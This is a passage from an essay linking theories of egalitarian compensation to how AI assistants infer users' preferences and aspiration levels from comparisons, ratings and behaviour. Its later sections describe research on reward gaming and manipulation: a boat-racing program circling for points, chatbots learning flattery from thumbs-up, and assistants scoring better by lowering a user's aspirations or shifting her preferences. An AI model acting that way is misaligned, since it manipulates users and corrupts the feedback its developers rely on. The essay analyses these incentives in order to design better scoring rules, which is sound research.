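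Scanlon offers a harder case, a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty. It would be odd to compensate him for the guilt, though he probably never chose his religion. Cohen responds that people should be compensated for disadvantages they didn't choose only if they would also choose to be without them. The believer thinks he ought to feel guilty, so he wouldn't choose to lose the guilt. But the music lover would be delighted if tickets were cheaper, because the price isn't part of what makes Berg good.

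This condition helps in Ana's case. Some of her dissatisfaction comes from falling short of her own standard. If she thinks a writer ought to mind that, this dissatisfaction is like the believer's guilt, and she has no claim to compensation for it. But if she can't afford childcare while she writes, that cost isn't part of what she values about writing, so she may have a claim to some help with it.

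Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, reports that Cohen later went further and gave up the view that nobody can claim compensation for a disadvantage she has chosen. He came to allow such a claim for a chosen taste if it rests on a judgement that the thing is really worth having. Louis could then claim compensation on the ground that he studied claret because he judged it the finest of drinks. Dworkin argued that a view like Cohen's simply amounts to equality of welfare. Knight thinks the revision does bring Cohen uncomfortably close to that, and suggests saying instead that such judgements may limit people's responsibility for their tastes.

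Dworkin's defenders also propose a test under which one person can demand compensation from another only if he thinks he is worse off, all things considered. The music lover wouldn't change places with someone who is happy with cheap pop songs, so he has no complaint. But he would gladly change places with someone who loves Berg and lives next to a subsidised concert hall. The test favours Dworkin only if the comparison includes people's tastes.

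Cohen seems right that a person can welcome a taste and regret its price. But that doesn't show that other people should pay for it. Whether they should depends very much on why the price is high. If claret is expensive because there is little of it and many people want it, every bottle Louis drinks is one that somebody else goes without. If cameras are expensive only because too few people buy them to make production cheap, Paul is paying for his unusual tastes. Subsidising him would still cost other people money, but he has a better case for a subsidy than Louis.

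### How far a shared measure of urgency can go

Scanlon, Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen would all normally support treating the haemophiliac, but for different reasons. Scanlon would cite the urgency of the patient's need, Dworkin would cite the insurance people would have bought, and Arneson would cite the patient's reduced opportunities. People can evidently agree that someone has a strong claim without agreeing about what well-being is.

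Scanlon considers whether urgency is a kind of convention. In a passage that Rawls quotes, he describes a standard that people construct for moral argument, the best available to "persons whose preferences diverge". On this reading, the city needs a list of interests that Ana, Ben, Louis and Paul could all accept as grounds for claims on one another. It doesn't need to discover how much health contributes to everyone's well-being. Nussbaum's minimum levels of capability could serve as such a list. They would also protect people who ask for too little, such as Jayamma at the brick kiln.

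Scanlon himself calls the reasons for using an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. If we call health urgent only because we already think sick people have strong claims, its urgency can't explain those claims. Treating urgency as a convention avoids this circularity, because the standard then rests on people's agreement. But the agreement may be unfair to minorities, such as the man with the monument, if most people have never felt a need like theirs.

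Even a fair list wouldn't settle how to weigh one urgent interest against another. Arrow imagines treatments that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Few people would agree to pay for those, however urgent it is to stay alive, so there has to be some limit on what urgent claims can cost. Most lists also wouldn't settle what to do about Paul. The city might avoid that dispute by opening a public darkroom, just as cities already subsidise swimming pools, without asking how anyone came to like photography.

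Under a measure of urgency, Ana and Ben have equal claims to the retraining place because their circumstances are equally good. Ana's 5 alone doesn't give her priority. If her disappointment had turned into depression, she would have a stronger claim, and so would Ben in the same condition. Otherwise the city can draw lots without deciding which of them has the better life.

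## Inferring a person's interests from choices and ratings

The city could interview Ana and Ben before drawing lots. An AI system that writes letters or gives advice to millions of people usually has much less information about each of them. It may have a record of which of two answers a user chose, whether she pressed a thumbs-up button, and what she did next. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same writing assistant, Ana for her novel and Ben for his gardening club's newsletter. The assistant's developers could learn different things about Ana's and Ben's demands from each kind of record.

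### Reward models and inverse reinforcement learning

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard procedure. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its earlier version.

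This procedure treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single shared preference. If Ana likes blunt criticism of her drafts and Ben likes encouragement, it treats at least one of them as mistaken. The data sets also don't reliably record who made each comparison, so it may be impossible to separate Ana's choices from Ben's afterwards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward and a program learns to behave in ways that earn as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If Ana opens her manuscript every evening and closes the assistant's suggestions unread, the program might infer that she values writing alone. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly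 than a list of what someone does in each situation. The review also reports that engineers have used the method to guide self-driving cars in places the cars hadn't seen before. The usual versions assume that people pursue their goals as well as possible, apart from random slips.

### What comparisons leave out

The standard model of a comparison, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

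P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the reward, or how much the person values an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same reward, she chooses each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent.

Suppose Ana values two drafts at 1 and 0, and Ben values them at 4 and 3. Both choose the first draft 73 per cent of the time. In general, we can add any constant c to all of one person's rewards without affecting her choices:

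σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If we measure Ana's rewards from the point where she counts a draft as good enough, raising her aspiration level by 3 lowers every reward by 3 but doesn't change her choices. Comparisons can therefore show how she ranks drafts, but not whether she thinks any are good enough. Fleurbaey and his co-authors wanted to keep people's rankings and leave out their aspirations, which comparison data do automatically.

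*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this ambiguity unproblematic because the constant doesn't change the order of the options. That is right if the assistant only has to pick a draft for Ana. But developers can't compare Ana's average reward with Ben's to find out which users the assistant serves badly, because the constants are arbitrary.

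A similar gap can appear between different kinds of work. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that rewards are comparable only among items that comparisons link. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't show whether a given poem is better than a given program.

Comparisons are also a poor guide to how much a person cares. We can add a temperature, τ, that makes choices more random as it rises:

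P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

If Ana's reward for A is 2 higher than for the alternative and her temperature is 2, she chooses A 73 per cent of the time. So does Ben if his reward for A is 1 higher and his temperature is 1. We can't tell from their choices whether Ana cares twice as much as Ben and chooses more carelessly. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses this model to personalise rewards, and requires the weights that each user puts on different qualities of an answer to add up to 1. The temperature can then be estimated, but only by assuming that nobody cares more about everything than anybody else does. Giving everyone's best life a score of 1 and worst life a score of 0 has the same drawback.

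Developers can look for other evidence of how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues used a data set in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. When they trained a reward model to treat wider agreement as a sign of a stronger preference, its score on a separate test rose by 3.0 percentage points. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and the time they took to answer didn't help. But agreement describes a group, so if Ana passionately prefers a draft that the other three workers mildly dislike, the three-to-one split won't show how much she cares.

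Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", seem more promising. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded feedback made 282 errors on a standard test, compared with 433 for the usual model. Its errors were also smaller. The average score gap between wrongly ranked answers fell from 3.8 to 0.5, though this may be partly because the new model's scores are less spread out. However, a person who rarely calls anything "much better" may have weak preferences or strict standards for using the phrase, so grading brings back some of the problem with marking habits.

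### When the system doesn't know who is choosing

Suppose Ana values a blunt reply at 2, a bland one at 0 and an encouraging one at −2, and Ben values them the other way round. Ana chooses blunt over bland 88 per cent of the time, and Ben 12 per cent. If half of all users are like Ana and half are like Ben, the pooled figure is 50 per cent for this pair and for the other two. A reward model trained on the pooled data gives all three replies the same score, so although the bland reply is nobody's favourite, the assistant has no reason to avoid it.

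In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) call the missing information hidden context, which here is the identity of the person choosing. They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers could then take a wide range for the blunt reply as a warning that people may disagree about it.

The warning can't always show what the disagreement is. If each user makes only one comparison, a population of people like Ana and Ben produces the same 50 per cent figures as people who choose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed group can't identify the types of people in it, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. In the example, if the logistic model is extended to rankings, Ana and Ben would each put the bland reply first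 12 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choosers.

If developers know which comparisons came from the same user, they can give her a reward model of her own. Most methods describe answers by features that are the same for everyone, such as bluntness and length, and give each user her own weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits the weights into two parts:

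user's weights = population's weights + user's deviation

If the population puts a weight of 0.2 on bluntness and Ana's deviation is 1.3, her weight is 1.5. Setting all the deviations to 0 leaves a single model for everyone, so developers can measure how much the personal part adds. The method recovered individual differences that its designers had built into artificial data. This check is necessary, but it is easier than finding unknown differences between real people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has the related aim of inferring a new person's rewards from only a few of her comparisons.

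With enough data, a personalised model can learn that Ana likes blunt criticism and Ben doesn't, but not that Ana is harder to satisfy than Ben. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) recentres each user's scores for mathematical convenience, which is harmless because the predicted choices stay the same. The recentred scores don't measure how satisfied each user is, because their centre is set by convention.

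### Approval and the rater's threshold

Approval ratings do depend on how much a person demands. When Ana decides whether to press thumbs-up, she judges one answer by itself, so a natural model is

P(approve) = σ(r − t)

where t is her threshold. Suppose Ana and Ben both value an answer at 1, but her threshold is 2 and his is 0. She approves it 27 per cent of the time and he approves it 73 per cent of the time.

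The threshold reflects both Ana's aspiration level and how strictly she marks. She may approve only paragraphs she would print unchanged, or she may save the thumbs-up for something exceptional. We also can't tell from her approvals that she values the answer as much as Ben does. If she valued it at −1 and had a threshold of 0, she would still approve it 27 per cent of the time. We know their values are equal only because that is given in the example.

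Pooling approvals from strict and lenient people can make a worse product look better. Suppose a company tests two assistants. Strict people like Ana rate the first, whose answers are worth 1.5, and lenient people like Ben rate the second, whose answers are worth 1. The first gets 38 per cent approval and the second gets 73 per cent, so the company picks the second.

It could avoid this by estimating a separate threshold for each rater, as long as the raters rate some of the same answers. Suppose both groups also rate a third assistant, with approval rates of 27 and 73 per cent.

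1. Convert each approval rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal r − t in the model. For the third assistant, they are −1 in Ana's group and 1 in Ben's.
2. Since both groups rated the same answers, the difference of 2 must come from their thresholds.
3. The first assistant's 38 per cent is −0.5 in log-odds. Adding 2 puts it on the scale of Ben's group, at 1.5.
4. The second assistant's 73 per cent is already on that scale, at 1, so the first assistant is better.

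Without the third assistant, the company couldn't tell strict raters from poor answers. Raters don't all have to judge the same answers, as long as a chain of shared answers connects them. For example, we can compare Ana's threshold with Ben's if a third person judged some of the same answers as Ana and some of the same answers as Ben. But each of the three has to approve some answers and reject others, because if someone approves everything, we learn only that her threshold is low.

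Like anchoring vignettes, the repair assumes that Ana and Ben value the shared answers equally. If the third assistant writes in a cheerful style that Ana dislikes, the calculation will count her dislike as strictness and make every other answer she rates look better than it is.

### Strict raters in real data

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a similar correction to 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including various language models, human writers and the first three sentences of the article. Fifteen raters scored them from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The model extends the approval model to scales with more than two answers. For each step from one score to the next,

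ln(P(higher score) / P(lower score)) = quality − difficulty − severity − step

Difficulty varies by criterion, since accuracy may be easier to achieve than coverage. Severity and step both vary by rater, and varying the step allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

T5, an older model, scored best among the language models on raw averages. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. One of these two models had severe raters, including one who kept mostly to the middle of the scale.

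This shows that a correction can change which system looks best, but not that the new order is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted their model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a version that included all the sources as a factor. Scores from 19 separate fits may not be on the same scale. Many summaries had only one rater, though most raters judged all 19 summaries of an article, which provided some overlap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters for each output and call their results a proof of concept.

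Raters can put items in nearly the same order and still have different thresholds for giving a particular rating. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness, and had nine language models rate 5,990 of them. The models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the models had much higher thresholds for classifying a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Across a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to have higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.52. A company that replaces human raters with a language model may therefore change the threshold for a given rating, and change it again when it upgrades the model.

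Thresholds make approvals an inefficient way to learn a ranking, even if everyone agrees on the order. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that people never make mistakes and approve an item exactly when its score is above their threshold. If two drafts have scores of 0.6 and 0.7, only the approvals of someone with a threshold between those scores can show which is better. Ana and Ben are both useful, because strict people separate the good from the very good and lenient people separate the bad from the very bad. But since nobody knows people's thresholds in advance, a nearly perfect ranking of n items requires on the order of n² people, while n log n comparisons are enough. For 1,000 drafts, ignoring constant factors, that is a million people compared with about 10,000 comparisons.

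Real thresholds may also vary from one moment to the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots already in public use, found that people often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and press it when the final answer arrives. They also tend to press it when the chatbot thanks them and says good night at the end of a conversation. A model that predicted approval therefore favoured long answers and flattery, and the developers stopped using it as a direct training target. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) classes a rater as making up her criteria on the spot if she scores two prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. Giving such a rater one fixed threshold wouldn't correct her ratings.

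Scores for single answers can also contain very little information. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used the text, workers' mouse movements and their gaze to predict their scores from 1 to 5, but the predictions explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Workers rarely changed their score during a session, and some may have tended to give high or low scores.

Approval seems to be related to something users care about. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), new Meta AI users whose share of thumbs-up ratings was 10 percentage points higher had 5 per cent higher odds of still using it in the second week. Better answers may have kept people coming back, or people who are easy to please may both approve more and stay longer. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation.

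### Goals and mistakes

To infer Ana's goals from what she does, we have to know how well she pursues them. Her behaviour may therefore be no more trustworthy than her ratings, even though she doesn't have to put a number on anything. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into actions and includes her biases and mistakes.

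Suppose a program could predict exactly what Ben would do in every situation, including that he would turn down the place in building design. That choice fits a man who prefers office work and chooses sensibly. It also fits a man who would love to be an architect but always gives up on things that once seemed out of reach, or one who wants to be an architect more than anything and reliably does the opposite of what he wants. More observation can't show which of these men Ben is, because the program can already predict everything he would do.

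Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of Ben's behaviour also fails, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that he wants nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that whatever he does is exactly what he wants at that moment. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour. These two add almost nothing to that information, while a realistic account of his goals and biases adds a good deal. Reversing both his goals and his planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the realistic one.

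They conclude that the program needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. The common assumption is that people make errors at random. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a "rationality parameter" then sets how often a person chooses the better option, from pure chance up to always. They object that people also make systematic errors, such as overestimating small probabilities, and often settle for an option that is good enough.

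When a person settles for an option, the choice could reveal their aspiration level, or how good an option must be for them to accept it. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to rewrite a paragraph seven times, and Ben accepts the first version. If the program assumes that people stop when a paragraph is good enough, it will infer that Ana has a higher aspiration level than Ben. But the same choices also fit the assumption that everyone weighs a better paragraph against the time it takes, and the program would then infer that Ana cares more about style or less about her time.

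*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a more practical approach, training a program on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The program did nearly as well as possible on an existing test of inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the paired rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. An engineer knows the reward for a robot moving blocks, but to train such a program on careers, someone would first have to say what was really good for people like Ben.

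### Which demands each kind of data can tell apart

The table assumes that developers know which data came from which user.

| | Different ranking | Higher aspiration level | Stricter marking | Greater need for resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Yes | No | No | Mixed with ranking |
| Approval ratings | Yes, with enough ratings | Mixed with strict marking | Mixed with aspirations | Mixed with ranking |
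| Behaviour | Only with assumptions about mistakes | Only with assumptions about when people stop | No | Mixed with ranking |

Suppose Ben always chooses much longer explanations of tax rules than Ana does. He may enjoy the detail, or he may need it to understand the rules as well as Ana does after reading one paragraph. His choices, approvals and reading habits could be the same either way, but asking him a few questions about tax would show which is true.

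The assistant also needs further evidence to tell whether Ana has high aspirations or just marks strictly, because her choices between any two paragraphs might be identical either way. Calibration questions like those in the well-being surveys would help, and the assistant could also look at what Ana does with paragraphs she hasn't approved. If she puts them in her novel unchanged and says she is pleased with them, she probably just marks strictly. If she keeps rewriting them late into the night, she probably has a high aspiration level.

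## Choosing what an AI system should promote for its user

Even if the writing assistant correctly identifies Ana's aspiration level as high and Ben's as low, its developers still have to decide how it should respond. It could try to meet Ana's standard, help her relax it, or ignore it and focus on how her life is going. This choice is part of what AI researchers call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as people want it to, or in ways that are good for them.

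### What the assistant could aim at

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to make a chapter perfect, and Ben tells it that anything will do for the newsletter. How it responds depends on what its developers designed it to follow.

| The assistant follows | For Ana, it | For Ben, it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | never stops revising | produces any text at all |
| Intentions | revises until the chapter is fit to send to a publisher | writes something short and readable |
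| Revealed preferences | revises late into the night, as she always chooses to | writes quick drafts, since he always accepts them |
| Informed preferences | stops where she would if she knew how little more revision helps | writes what he would want if he had seen better newsletters |
| Interests | weighs the chapter against her sleep and her friends | weighs a better newsletter against his afternoon in the garden |

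Almost nobody wants an assistant that takes instructions literally. In one well-known case, engineers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. An assistant that follows what Ana and Ben mean would avoid most such failures, but their intentions may be unwise, as when Ana fully intends to revise until three every morning.

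An assistant that follows revealed preferences, the ones people show by their choices, gives users more of what they already pick. Ana gets more revision even if she wishes she could stop. Developers can try to correct for ignorance by asking what she and Ben would choose if they were well informed and reasoned well. But a person who knows all the facts can still ask a great deal of life, or very little.

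If the assistant promotes interests, it can treat Ana's lost sleep as bad for her whatever she thinks of it. It then needs a list of goods and a way to weigh them. The assistant also can't decide what it may do only by knowing what is good for Ana, since stealing another writer's plot might be good for her.

Tan and colleagues criticise the common view that an assistant should satisfy its user's preferences as far as possible. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values, as Haybron also held, have no common measure. They therefore think that learning a reward from people's choices suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, as Ana might give up some polish to finish a letter sooner. They also object that rational choice theory provides no way to tell acceptable preferences from unacceptable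 ones.

They would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and specialised systems with the standards of their roles, which everyone affected should help negotiate. A good editor tells Ana when her changes have stopped improving the chapter and tells Ben that his newsletter is fine. People who disagree about the good life can often agree about what an editor should do, much as they can agree that a sick person has an urgent claim. But a general assistant has no such settled role, so people who disagree about whether it should mention Ana's sleep will also disagree about what a good assistant is.

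### Scoring answers by how well they support flourishing

Other researchers have tried to specify interests directly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how far a language model's answers support a good life. Its designers, mostly from the companies Gloo and Valkyrie Intelligence, score models on seven dimensions: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality.

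The benchmark has 1,229 questions. By the shares Hilliard and colleagues list, about 69 per cent are questions with a correct answer, such as which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer. The rest ask for advice, for example on whether to pay off debt or save. Other language models judge the advice, each acting as an expert in one dimension. A judge answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the advice, and each yes adds or subtracts points. Harmful advice loses 100 points, which brings its score to zero. Judges for other dimensions also score an answer if it is relevant to their subject, so financial advice that recommends talking to one's family can earn points for relationships.

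For each dimension, a model's score combines its correct answers, its advice on that dimension, and what it says about that dimension when answering other questions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven:

overall = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7)

A geometric mean falls sharply if any of the numbers is low, so a model can't easily make up for bad advice about health with excellent advice about money. Of the 28 models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 72 out of 100 overall, 88 for finances and 43 for faith. The average was 60. The designers set a target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

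These scores depend heavily on the choice of dimensions. Without faith, for example, o3 would have scored 78. Six of the seven dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He identified five things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, then added financial stability because it helps people keep the others. He regarded a religious community as a route to flourishing, not a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research by the Barna Group found that people active in a church tend to do better in other respects. That suggests faith is useful, but not that it belongs on the list. Their better reason is that many religious people consider communion with God central to a good life, though this applies only to those people.

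The formula also gives every dimension the same weight for every user. Raising any dimension by a tenth has the same effect on the overall score, whether the user is a monk or someone who has gone bankrupt.

The judges' questions also rest on assumptions about users. Twelve of the roughly 30 points depend on whether an answer reflects the principles of the relevant dimension, and another on whether it strongly encourages or persuades the user to act on them. Judges can give a point for sensitivity to people's diverse values, but none of the 25 questions is about whether the answer helps the user do what she was trying to do. Suppose Ben asks a question from the benchmark: he has looked for his purpose for a while without finding it, so does he not have one? An answer earns a point for deepening his sense of purpose, so one that truthfully tells him plenty of contented people never find a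 purpose will probably score lower.

The definitions also reintroduce people's demands. Hilliard and colleagues define good relationships partly as ones as satisfying as the person would want. By that definition, an assistant could improve Ana's friendships by persuading her to expect less of her friends. The benchmark wouldn't detect this, because it scores single answers. Its designers acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish on a model's advice would require following them over time.

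In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the questions to 807 and scored 20 models by two sets of criteria, one general and one Christian. The average score was 78 by the general criteria and 61 by the Christian ones. The gap was 31 points for faith but only 5 for health. In one example, someone with a successful career feels empty and asks how to find a deeper purpose. Models typically advise her to reflect on what matters to her. That advice scores well by the general criteria and badly by the Christian ones, because Skytland and colleagues understand purpose as a calling from God that people don't create for themselves.

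They conclude that current models aren't neutral and default to a secular outlook. The results support this, although answers also lose points under the Christian criteria for leaving out Scripture when the user hasn't mentioned religion. The general score isn't very stable, since o3 rose from 72 on the original questions to 84 on the revised ones. If developers trained an assistant on either score, it would promote one account of a good life to Ana and Ben without asking whether they accept it.

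### Letting users and communities set the aims

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to avoid this by letting users set their own aims. They argue that alignment work has focused on preventing harm, and that an assistant can avoid every harm this work targets and still be mediocre or flatter its user. They want assistants to actively support flourishing, as a good lawyer or doctor does by offering better judgement than the client's own but leaving her the decision.

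They distinguish "consented guidance," which a user has authorised, from "technocratic imposition." Ana could ask the assistant to keep her working on her novel on evenings when she would rather watch television. Ben could choose an assistant that just does what he asks. If Ana's perfectionism makes her miserable, she could also ask the assistant to help her care less about her prose, and it would then be lowering her standards with her authorisation.

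This works well for Ana, who knows what she wants help with, but less well for people who ask for little because they have never seen better. Jayamma, the brick worker who saw nothing wrong in earning less than the men, would have been unlikely to set up an assistant to tell her about equal pay. Laukkonen and colleagues also want communities to adapt AI systems to local values, with many centres of oversight and no single authority. But a woman's community may have taught her to want little. If users and communities both set the system's aims, developers need a rule for when the two disagree.

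Developers already write down some general aims. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written charter of principles. They also describe behavioural specifications, such as OpenAI's, which can combine broad objectives with more detailed rules and ways of resolving conflicts between them. They think a charter suits broad principles better than close adaptation to one person. Developers can use a charter to make an assistant attend to people's well-being, but they can't specify in it how good Ana's chapter has to be.

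Full-Stack Alignment is a proposal to align organisations and institutions along with AI models, using "thick" models of value that include people's practices, roles and norms. These would give AI systems a richer record of what people value. Where a thin record shows only that a user named Ana preferred one draft to another, a thick one might show that she considers harsh criticism part of a writer's training and would feel insulted by flattery. An assistant with that record could probably tell a demand she stands by from one she made in a bad mood.

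Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that Full-Stack Alignment is largely descriptive. Its supporters specify what coherent values would look like but provide no mechanism for training or controlling a system to produce them. Even with a fuller description of Ana's values, the assistant still wouldn't know what to do when writing well conflicts with her health.

### When it is easier to change the user

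An assistant that learns from its user's reactions can get better reactions by serving her better or by changing how she reacts. Suppose developers score it by how far Ana's achievement exceeds her aspiration level:

score = achievement − aspiration

The assistant can raise her achievement by 1 with 10 units of effort, or lower her aspiration by 2 with 1 unit, perhaps by mentioning often enough that hardly anyone reads first novels. Lowering her aspiration raises the score twice as much with a tenth of the effort. If discouraging remarks happen to raise the score, training will make them more common, even if nobody intends it.

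Thumbs-up ratings create the same incentive. If the assistant persuades Ana to lower her standards to Ben's, she will approve the same answers as often as he does, even though the answers are no better. A company that charges for each revision would instead gain by making Ben harder to please.

Developers could remove the incentive to lower Ana's aspirations by changing the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Gain from raising achievement by 1 | Gain from lowering aspiration by 2 |
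|---|---|---|
| Achievement minus current aspiration | 1 | 2 |
| Achievement minus aspiration at the start | 1 | 0 |
| Achievement minus current aspiration, with a penalty of 1 for each point that aspiration has moved | 1 | 0 |
| Improvement since the start, judged by her final standard | 1 | 0 |

Using Ana's aspiration at the start works because developers then subtract the same number whatever the assistant does. Discouraging her no longer affects the assistant's score, so it may still do so by accident. A penalty can make it more careful. If the penalty is λ for each point, lowering her aspiration by 2 changes the score by 2 − 2λ, so λ has to be at least 1 to remove the incentive and more than 1 to make discouragement lower the score. But the penalty also applies when Ana has asked for help with her perfectionism.

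For the last rule, Ana compares her present position with her earlier one. If her achievement was a₀ and is now a₁, and her final aspiration level is s₁, the improvement is

(a₁ − s₁) − (a₀ − s₁) = a₁ − a₀

Her aspiration level doesn't affect the comparison, just as it doesn't when she compares two drafts. But she has to remember her earlier position accurately, and the assistant might influence her memory too. The rule also fails if the assistant changes what she values, not just how much of it she demands. If it persuades her that crosswords matter more than novels, she will count finished crosswords as an improvement.

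Evidence suggests that software can influence people without any attempt to persuade them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. Aspirations may be harder to shift than a mood, but an assistant that someone uses every day for years has much longer to shift them.

### Earlier, later and idealised preferences

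In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the general form of this problem, in which a person's preferences change over time and an AI system can influence them. Developers then have to decide which of those preferences to use when scoring the system.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. If each exposure is scored by his preferences at the time, the first is worth −100 and each later one is worth 100. Three exposures total 100, and each further one adds another 100. Under this rule, a system with more than two steps does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers who train recommender systems to maximise clicks over time are implicitly using the same rule.

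Scoring by his initial preferences protects him, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he likes, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's initial preferences and then encourages unhealthy habits of thought that he might otherwise have come to question. Ben's assistant would still be urging him to become an architect if it had learned his preferences when he was sixteen, but might never mention architecture if it had learned them when he was forty.

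Another of their cases, adapted from Parfit, is closer to Ana's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would then come to dislike the poet's life. The assistant should encourage him if it goes by his current preferences, but not if it goes by the ones he would acquire as a result. If it leaves him alone, though, he keeps his ambition and has reason to complain that it didn't help.

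We could instead idealise Derek's preferences by asking what he would want if he knew how both lives would turn out, but this doesn't tell us which Derek to start from. He already puts poetry above happiness, so learning that he would be unhappy may not change his mind, whereas Derek the disillusioned poet would probably choose differently given the same facts.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count and found that each either could lead to influence people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be practical. One of the eight allows a system to influence people only when the result is unambiguously desirable. Kanwal and Tran explain this as requiring the system's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always meets that requirement, and often little else does. For example, the assistant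 couldn't tell Ben about the retraining place if he might become someone who would resent hearing about it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people and propose limits on how. An assistant shouldn't create too much conflict between a user's immediate wants and her longer-term values, or make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. She should endorse the outcome when she looks back. When it is unclear what she wants, the assistant should keep her options open. They also limit how far the assistant may move her preferences:

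d₀ + d₁ + … + d_T ≤ B, and every dₜ ≤ δ

Here dₜ is the distance at time t between the preferences she is expected to have with the assistant and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. B limits the total distance, and δ limits the distance at any one time.

Suppose Ana's aspiration level would have stayed at 8 without the assistant, and the limit δ is 0.5. The assistant then can't lower her aspiration to 6, but if its score is her achievement minus her current aspiration, it can still raise its score by lowering her aspiration to 7.5. The limit reduces the manipulation but doesn't remove the incentive for it, so developers would also need a better scoring rule.

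Requiring Ana's endorsement adds limited protection, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences she has at the end. Once the assistant has taught her to expect little of her writing, she may be content with what it did. Protection must therefore come mainly from the limit on influence, which depends on the baseline. They suggest comparing the assistant with minimal intervention in some settings and with a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. Jayamma, for example, would have gone on accepting low pay without the assistant.

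Kanwal and Tran leave the distances and limits for others to choose. They also assume that the assistant is trying to improve the user's true well-being, which they take to include both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. Developers who adopted their limits would still have to decide what to do when the two conflict.

### How much to leave to the user

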